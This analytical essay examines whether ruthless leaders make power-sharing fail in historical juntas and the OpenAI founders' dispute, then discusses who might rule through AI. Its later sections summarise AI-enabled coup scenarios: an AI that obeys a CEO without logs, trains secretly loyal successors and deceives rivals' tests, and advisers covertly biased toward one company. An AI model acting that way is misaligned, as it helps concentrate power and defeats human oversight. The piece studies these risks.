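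Collective leadership worked rather well in the Soviet Union after 1964, although Torigian also argues that if it failed even at these moments, when the dangers of one-man rule were so obvious, it is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him that year with the help of the political police, and he lived in retirement. Baturo and Olar (2026) write in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* that the leaders then agreed that nobody should use appointments to build up overwhelming personal power. They also write that members of the Politburo, as the Presidium was now called, left only when they died. This is not quite true, since Leonid Brezhnev forced out Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state, in 1977. Still, the arrangement lasted about twenty years without any member killing another, even though these men had made their careers under Stalin.

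### Iraq's Ba'ath leadership

People often blame Saddam Hussein's character for the end of Iraq's ruling group. He replaced Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr as president on 16 July 1979. Six days later, at a conference of the ruling Ba'ath party, he accused members of collaborating with Syria. *1979 Ba'ath Party Purge* reports 68 arrests and 21 executions. Raters scored Saddam very high on sadism, as they did Hitler and Kim Jong-il.

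But the group had begun to break up nine years earlier, before Hussein was in charge. Goldring and Matthews describe how three officers, al-Bakr, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, led the coup of July 1968. They became president, defence minister and interior minister, and all three sat on the Revolutionary Command Council. So did Hussein, though he had played only a small part in the coup and commanded no significant forces. By 1970 he was quarrelling with al-Tikriti, and he persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti and later sent him into exile, where an assassin killed him. A year after that, al-Bakr sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador.

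Al-Bakr's two partners had just helped him overthrow a president, so he hardly needed an unusual personality to suspect them. He then overlooked the real threat, Hussein, who as a civilian with no troops must have looked much safer than a general. Hussein outlasted all three of the original leaders.

Character may also have helped start the quarrel. Al-Bakr and al-Tikriti might have gone on distrusting each other quietly if a colleague had not exploited al-Bakr's fears. A manipulative person can exploit such fears in a suspicious group without any force of his own, and will probably do so more often than other people.

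By 1979 there was little power left to share. The council had absorbed the party's command in 1977, and a personality cult was growing up around Hussein, according to EBSCO's *Saddam Hussein Takes Power in Iraq*. Anyone who failed to rally to him risked suspicion. Hussein's purge that year therefore doesn't explain why the original bargain failed, though it does reveal something about him. The timing makes sense for any new ruler, because Goldring and Matthews cite evidence that dictators purge when their colleagues are temporarily unable to hit back. The scale is harder to explain, because al-Bakr had removed Ammash by making him an ambassador, whereas Hussein, already president, staged a public purge and had 21 people killed within weeks.

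Baturo and Olar, citing Kanan Makiya's history of the regime, give Saddam Hussein as an example of a dictator who purged people even when they posed no threat, and did so to indulge himself. If that is right, his character explains the cruelty of the 1979 purge better than it explains the failure of the bargain in 1970.

### Brazil's generals and Chile's

Brazil's armed forces overthrew President João Goulart in 1964. The army's most senior commanders planned the coup, with support from almost all high-ranking officers, according to *Military dictatorship in Brazil*. Five generals then held the presidency in turn: Humberto Castelo Branco, Artur da Costa e Silva, Emílio Médici, Ernesto Geisel and João Figueiredo. None served a second term. When a stroke disabled Costa e Silva in 1969, the three service ministers governed for two months until Médici took office. In 1985 Figueiredo handed over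 to a civilian government.

Country Studies describes a split among Brazil's officers between those who thought the armed forces should keep to their professional duties and hard-liners who thought politicians were ready to betray the country to communism. Castelo Branco kept would-be coup-makers in check, but he had to accept Costa e Silva, his army minister, as his successor. Castro (2000), in *The Military and Politics in Brazil*, finds that holding power and using repression deepened the divisions within the armed forces. In 1977 Geisel dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, a hard-liner who wanted the presidency. The other generals sided with Geisel, and Frota retired.

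Some accounts explain the bargain partly by the officers' values. Brown University Library's *Military Rule* describes Castelo Branco as relatively moderate and the officers as devoted to "legalism", an attachment to legal forms that led them to cover their rule with elections and decrees. But Castelo Branco could not choose his own successor, and the harsher men who followed him also gave up power. Médici presided over the worst of the torture and censorship, then left office on schedule in 1974.

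Brazil's circumstances made this easier. Losing carried little risk, since a general who failed to become president could retire on a pension among friends. The army had a chain of command and a procedure for promotion, and no faction could expect to rule without the others. These men had also risen through decades of ordinary promotion, and the coup had met little resistance, so no violent struggle had determined who reached the top. Brazil's rulers differed from Iraq's in both character and circumstances, so the Brazilian case alone can't show which mattered.

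Chile is a closer comparison. Its officers had also risen by promotion, and in 1973 they also overthrew a left-wing government. According to Goldring and Matthews, the chiefs of the armed forces agreed that each would have one vote, decisions would have to be unanimous and the chair would rotate. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief, took the first turn. He then made the others give up rotation and accept majority rule. Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force, resisted, and there were rumours that air force officers wanted to make him president. Pinochet expelled him in 1978 and ruled until 1990.

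Pinochet may have been more domineering than Castelo Branco, but he also had an opportunity that Castelo Branco lacked. He led a disciplined army facing three smaller services, while the rivals in Brazil belonged to the same army and could count on parts of it. If one member has most of the troops, a rule that the chair must rotate depends on his goodwill. We can't tell what Castelo Branco would have done in Pinochet's position.

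### Would anyone have done the same?

The case that character hardly matters rests on the situation these rulers face. A ruler shares power with a man who has troops and has already carried out one coup. No court will enforce the man's promises. Whoever moves first will probably win, and the loser may die. Each knows that the other is thinking about this, so each has a reason to move first, even if both would rather live in peace. Even a kind man would be in danger if he waited, so on this view, replacing the members with gentler people would not prevent the conflict.

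This is consistent with repeated games, in which even a man with some goodwill will attack if he is nearly certain to win. It also explains Beria's fall, where the men who disagreed about what to do ended up on the same side, and what happens when someone learns that he is about to lose his post. Baturo and Olar describe how Niger's president decided in July 2023 to dismiss the head of his guard, who overthrew him two days later. In 1991 the Soviet prime minister and the head of the KGB, the political police, heard that Mikhail Gorbachev was going to replace them and joined a coup against him.

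Leaders in similar positions have treated their colleagues very differently. Baturo and Olar compared 402 autocrats in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year, a dictator dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved about one in seven to another job. They counted everyone who left the cabinet as dismissed, including some who died or retired. Some dictators relied mainly on dismissals and others mainly on transfers, even when they faced serious threats. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight security chiefs between 1994 and 2020. He gave seven of them other posts, and the eighth retired. After adjusting for failed coups, institutions and other circumstances, dictators who dismissed more people tended to lose power sooner, and those who transferred more people tended to last longer.

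The rulers who purged least lasted longest, which counts against the extreme version of the situational view, that every ruler must purge or lose power. But these officials were mostly subordinates rather than equals, and the ruler could move them from one ministry to another. Baturo and Olar also warn that their data can't prove that transfers cause long rule.

They also do not show that temperament explains which method a ruler chose. Baturo and Olar think a full explanation would need biography and psychology, and note that there are no reliable personality measurements for dictators. How often a ruler dismisses people is also a poor measure of ruthlessness. Gorbachev relied on dismissals far more than Brezhnev did, but few people would call him more ruthless. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire began with bloody purges, then spent decades rotating officials through lucrative jobs and reshuffled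 his cabinet 60 times. His character presumably stayed the same, but over time fewer people could challenge him.

Differences between rulers are clearer in what they did to the people they defeated.

| Place and year | Who lost | What force he had | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 1953 | Beria | The political police | Shot |
| Moscow, 1957 | Molotov and his allies | None | Minor posts |
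| Baghdad, 1970 | Al-Tikriti | The armed forces | Exiled, then assassinated |
| Baghdad, 1979 | 68 party members | Probably little | 21 executed |
| Brasília, 1977 | Frota | The army ministry | Retired |
| Santiago, 1978 | Leigh | The air force | Dismissed |

Fear alone does not explain which rivals rulers killed. It would lead them to kill the rivals who could hit back and spare the rest, which fits the execution of Beria and the survival of Molotov. But Frota and Leigh had forces behind them and lived, while the Iraqis purged in 1979 seem to have had little force and many of them were killed. The difference may come from the ruler's temperament or from the organization's customs, since professional armies are used to retiring generals, and parties that began as conspiracies are used to punishing traitors. Such customs can change within a few years, though, as when the Soviet party stopped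 shooting its defeated leaders.

How a ruling group treats the losers of one quarrel affects the next one too. A man who expects to be retired on a pension if he loses has much less reason to strike first than one who expects to be shot. A single cruel ruler can therefore make his successors' situation more dangerous, so what looks like pure circumstance in one generation may be the result of a ruler's character in the one before.

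### Choosing only the famous tyrants

These episodes are all well known, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose that 60 of 100 ruling groups included a very ruthless member, and that this made no difference, with half of the groups ending in bloodshed whether or not they had one. Someone who studied only the 50 violent groups would find a ruthless member in 30 of them and might well blame him for the violence. But 30 of the 50 peaceful groups would have included one too.

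Groups whose members shared power peacefully also attract less attention. Médici's regime tortured its opponents, but researchers don't study him as a man who could not share power, because he did share it. Stalin and Saddam Hussein appear in nearly every discussion of malevolent leaders, while the nine members of Lesotho's military council, which ruled from 1986 to 1991, appear in almost none.

Goldring and Matthews' list is better because they chose their 32 groups to cover many regions, sizes and types of regime, regardless of how notorious the leaders were. But they could include only groups with adequate sources, and a junta that quarrelled in public leaves more sources than one that governed quietly and then gave up power. Nobody has yet rated the 289 members on dark traits, so we can't compare the traits of groups that purged members with those of groups that didn't.

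## Who would end up in a small ruling group that relies on AI?

Most of the ruling groups described so far took power with the help of soldiers or a party. An AI-empowered ruling group might need neither, so different people could end up in it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how such a group could take power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and later writers have added scenarios and arguments. This work suggests who would get the opportunity to take power. It doesn't measure their personalities, but their careers give some idea of what they would be like.

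### Four routes to power

| Route | What the person would control | Filter already passed | Best evidence on traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Military AI that obeys him personally | Elections, or promotion within a ruling party | Expert ratings of candidates and autocrats |
| Leader of an AI company | AI systems secretly loyal to him, or better than anyone else's | Founding a company, or promotion within one | Studies of managers |
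| Senior security official | Military or police AI, or the means to hack it | Decades of promotion and vetting | Studies of managers, past juntas |
| Mixed council | A share in one national AI project | Appointment, after one of the filters above | None for the council as a whole |

A head of state could take over without appearing to seize power. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes a flawed command structure in which developers train military AI systems to obey a head of state or an official instead of the law. These systems would follow illegal orders, which soldiers sometimes refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "self-coup" for a power grab by people already in office.

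Experts rate elected strongmen about one standard deviation harsher than other candidates, though an unknown part of that gap reflects their reputations. Averages across dozens of countries are little help in predicting who would rule with a small group that relies on AI, because very few heads of state would have the chance. A leader would need control of some of the world's best AI, which for now probably means leading the United States or China.

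The most detailed account of the company route is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from 2025. It assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, and that nobody can reliably check afterwards which goals a system has. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He pretends to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks. The AI then trains its successor to be secretly loyal to him, and each later model passes the loyalty on. The team's guesses at the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming AI systems don't take over themselves.

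Executives who rose inside a company were selected by promotion, and workplace studies find that dark traits correlate with rank at somewhere between 0 and 0.15. Founders did not need to be promoted, but they had to impress investors and recruits, often on short acquaintance, which is when narcissists do best. They also had to be willing to start something that would probably fail, so successful founders, like successful plotters, may include an unusual number of gamblers. Some founders keep enough voting shares that nobody can dismiss them for behaviour that would get a hired manager fired. Founders are therefore likely to accept more risk than managers and perhaps to be more narcissistic, but this is an inference from what founding a company requires, and it gives no reason to expect them to be crueller.

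Security officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup today. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson points out that military coups mostly come from very senior officers, who already have the authority to give orders. They still depend on how other units respond. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. An official in charge of autonomous weapons, or of hacking tools that could disable everyone else's, would have less need to persuade other units.

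Decades of promotion probably remove impulsive and hostile officers more reliably than cold and fearless ones. Vetting for secret work mainly checks for things like debts, crimes and foreign contacts. None of the four routes includes a test for callousness. Althaus and Baumann suggest that institutions could develop one, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* mentions the idea of making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies.

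The mixed route is the most likely to produce a small ruling coalition. In Hadshar's scenario, the American government fears losing to China and merges all the country's AI projects under a council of nine officials and laboratory executives. The leading company gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. AI Futures Project's story has a similar committee with "many big egos", and some members consider grabbing more power.

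One person could end up ruling alone on the other three routes. AI Futures Project thinks that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes already look more like one-person takeovers than group conspiracies, and that powerful AI could make human allies even less necessary. A coalition would then form mainly where nobody could shut the others out. Some members would be content with a share, while others would have taken everything if they could, and their colleagues might not be able to tell which were which. Members whom a president appointed in an emergency wouldn't have chosen one another.

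### The fight over who would control OpenAI

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, quarrelled in 2017 over who would control a technology they thought could dominate the world. A lawsuit made the quarrel public, along with emails from the time and what each side now says about them.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans across the board. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, and in the autumn Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that he said he needed full control because he had been burned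 by not having it, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. An earlier OpenAI statement says that he withheld funding during the talks.

On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

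They had doubts about Altman too. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they told him they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements during the talks, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." Musk replied within hours that this was "the final straw", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He later left, and Altman became chief executive.

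Musk says he was the one betrayed. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman responded that Musk was trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

The courts haven't settled who is right. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, as DW reports. The verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jury never ruled on the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had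 said during the trial that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Several witnesses, including former colleagues, described Altman as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*.

A second struggle came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless he returned, and he was back within a week. A law firm hired under the new board later reported that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct had not made his removal necessary.

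These events fit the view that ambitious people can't share control, but they could also be explained by the situation. If the founders were right that one person might end up controlling AGI, even modest people would have had reason to care who that was. Everyone in the 2017 dispute feared that somebody else would become a dictator, and the two founders who argued most clearly against one-man control also admitted to holding back the truth. People who fear a rival's AI may be more likely to start or join an AI company, and they will bring the same suspicion to their partners.

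One dispute can't show how often such partnerships fail. This one is well known because it went to court, whereas founders who divided control amicably left no trial record. Each side also had its own reasons for choosing which documents to publicize. The dispute was less dangerous than those inside the old juntas because Musk could leave and start a rival company, nobody risked prison by losing, and a judge heard the case. Members of a ruling group would have none of these protections.

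### Would ruthless rulers calm down once they had won?

Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that anyone who used AI to take over the world would probably be worse than the average person. He points out that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to take over are not a random sample. He expects that "a pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person" might seize power for himself and a small group. He cites no studies for this and relies on the idea that most people would refuse to take over.

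This selection effect is stronger when more ordinary people would refuse. Suppose that 100 people have the opportunity and ten of them are ruthless. If half of the ruthless people and one in 20 of the others took it, the ruthless would make up about 53 per cent of those who try. If a hostile country seemed about to take over the world, eight of the ten ruthless people and a third of the others might decide to act first, and the ruthless would then make up only 21 per cent. The chief executive in the AI Futures scenario starts out closer to the people who are not ruthless but act out of fear. He wants to cure cancer and fears that a panicking government will misuse AI, though he also likes being in control.

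Davidson adds that whether someone seizes power depends less on his long-term goals than on how strongly he feels bound to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's freedom. An idealist who is certain he knows what is best for humanity could therefore end up in the ruling group without being callous or vain. He might still be a difficult partner if he thought compromising with his co-rulers would ruin the future.

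Davidson also suggests that a ruler with dark traits might behave better once his power was secure. Many people with these traits do harm because it gets them something, such as money or safety. A ruler who already controlled the world and had advanced technology and material abundance would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

This works fairly well for greed. One commenter replying to Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that people's wants keep growing. Two hundred years ago, nobody would have called air conditioning a basic need. The commenter suggested a common model in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction and nobody ever has enough. Even in this model, abundance makes a greedy co-ruler more cautious.

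Suppose that five co-rulers hold equal shares, and one of them considers attacking the rest. If he wins he takes everything, and if he loses he falls to an ordinary standard of living. Suppose also that his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth. If each share is worth *s* times an ordinary living, he gains by attacking only if his chance of winning is above ln(*s*)/ln(5*s*). That threshold is 59 per cent when a share is worth ten times an ordinary living, 81 per cent at 1,000 times, and 90 per cent at a million times. It rises because a richer ruler has more to lose, while a fivefold gain adds the same satisfaction at any level of wealth.

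The result is different for a man with strong dominance motivation, because he wants other people to submit to him and abundance doesn't provide that. Suppose he cares only about his position, values being one of five equals half as much as ruling alone, and places no value on losing. He will attack whenever his chance of winning is above 50 per cent, however rich the group becomes, because technology can't create more than one top position.

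A domineering ruler could dominate the public instead and leave his colleagues alone. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want is for others to treat them in certain ways, such as loving them or cowering before them. Another replied that a dictator could get this through fear and submission. The first doubted that AI companions would be a good enough substitute for real people, while the second expected them to be. If AI courtiers could satisfy a domineering ruler, he would be less dangerous to everyone, including his colleagues. But they may not satisfy a ruler who measures himself against his equals.

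In experiments by Maner and his colleagues, leaders with strong dominance motivation served their groups when nobody could take their position, which gives Davidson's hope some support. A lone ruler would be in that position if nobody else could interfere with his AI systems, but co-rulers could still remove one another. A co-ruler who lied or hoarded weapons for instrumental reasons would therefore still have those reasons because of his colleagues, even if their subjects had become harmless.

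Davidson also names motives for harming people that would remain even if a ruler's power were secure. Humans sometimes do terrible things out of sadism or revenge, and a secure ruler might settle old scores. If Saddam Hussein purged people who posed no threat, as has been claimed, that would be an example.

### What AI changes about who rises

Large undertakings have so far needed many people. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that obedient AI systems could also do the work of a dictator's supporters.

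The need for allies was also one of the few things that favoured trustworthy contenders. The chief executive in the AI Futures scenario needs only a few employees to do what he says for an afternoon, without understanding why. Even a man everyone distrusted could get them to do that, as long as he already held the right position.

For now, a leader still needs other people to get into a small ruling group that relies on AI. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. The need for allies doesn't always restrain a leader, as that case shows, but he has to keep the loyalty of a few hundred skilled people. The more of the research AI does, the less a threat to resign matters. A chief executive whom engineers trusted in the early years could later stop earning that trust, and nobody would be in a position to punish him.

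Companies can also choose which outsiders get their best systems. A 2026 post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, objects that whichever laboratory develops the most capable model makes these decisions without clear rules or democratic accountability. A leader who could choose who gets access would gain clients who depend on him, and they would be poor judges of whether he keeps his word to equals.

A fast rise to power could instead select less strongly for ruthlessness. An AI-empowered ruling group might come to power in a year or two, without a civil war and perhaps without anyone planning it. In Hadshar's scenario, the council starts as a response to competition from China. Its members gain control of the economy because AI companies come to provide most of the government's tax revenue and the council directs the AI workforce. They don't have to kill rivals or survive purges. People who came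 to power this way would probably be about as ruthless as senior officials and executives in general, who the workplace evidence suggests are only slightly more ruthless than the public.

Even if careers select only weakly for ruthlessness, a small group of people in a position to take over may well include someone extremely ruthless. If there were about 30 such people and they were no more ruthless than the public, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them was more than two standard deviations above average. The weak selection found in ordinary careers raises the share of people that ruthless from 2.3 to about 5 per cent, which raises the chance to about 79 per cent. That person matters most if one individual can act alone and unseen, and less if an attempt needs the agreement of several others, because most of them would be ordinary.

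A fast rise also gives people less time to learn about one another. Guerrilla commanders had years to find out who kept his promises. Members of an emergency council might know each other mainly from hearings and negotiations, where people are either on their best behaviour or openly hostile. In the AI Futures scenario, the rival chief executives are already on bad terms with the leading one and demand to inspect his systems. The government lets them, but the AI fools them in their tests, and officials attribute their remaining suspicion to envy.

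AI might also change which risk-takers attempt a takeover. A coup plotter who relies on soldiers risks his life from the moment he approaches the first colonel. The chief executive in the scenario risks less, because he can deny everything and decide later whether to use the loyal systems he has made, so more cautious people might try. But AI Futures Project points out that a takeover by a chief executive with loyal AI looks the same from the outside as one in which the AI is using him and will later turn on him. He can't inspect its goals, so he would need to be unreasonably confident that it was on his side. People who could doubt their own judgment about this would hold back, so a group that came to power this way would include a disproportionate number of people who couldn't.

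### Advice from AI

An AI adviser that understood the situation better than its user might correct this kind of misjudgement. Davidson expects AI to handle threats and commitments better than humans do, and thinks a person who followed its advice could do equally well. Overconfidence is the clearest example, because two co-rulers who both overrate their chances may reject every bargain. If an honest adviser told them the true odds and both believed it, they could agree on a split.

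Accurate advice doesn't always favour peace, though. In the earlier example, two co-rulers split something worth 100, and an attacker gains on average only if his chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. If one of them wrongly thought his chance was 50 per cent when a surprise attack would succeed 70 per cent of the time, an honest adviser would correct the mistake that had been keeping the peace, and could also help him plan the attack. Better information can prevent fights that start because someone misjudges his chances, but not those that start because he wants to be on top.

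In the scenarios, AI advice does both good and harm. The fictional chief executive discusses his plan with an AI that never refuses him, and the more they talk, the more convinced he becomes that it could work. Later, when other members of the oversight committee consider grabbing power, the company's AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The committee stays peaceful only because the AI is secretly loyal to one member, who has already won. Because the scenarios are invented, they can show how AI advice might affect a ruling group but not how often it would.

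The effect of an AI adviser depends on whom it serves. If each member has his own, each gets better at both spotting plots and making them, and the member with the best system has an advantage that the others may not be able to measure. If they all share one, they can at least start from the same facts, but whoever controls it can shape what they believe. In Hadshar's scenario, every adviser on the council runs on one company's systems and subtly favours that company, and less advanced models can't detect this bias. A shared adviser would help only if the members could check that none of them had tampered with it.
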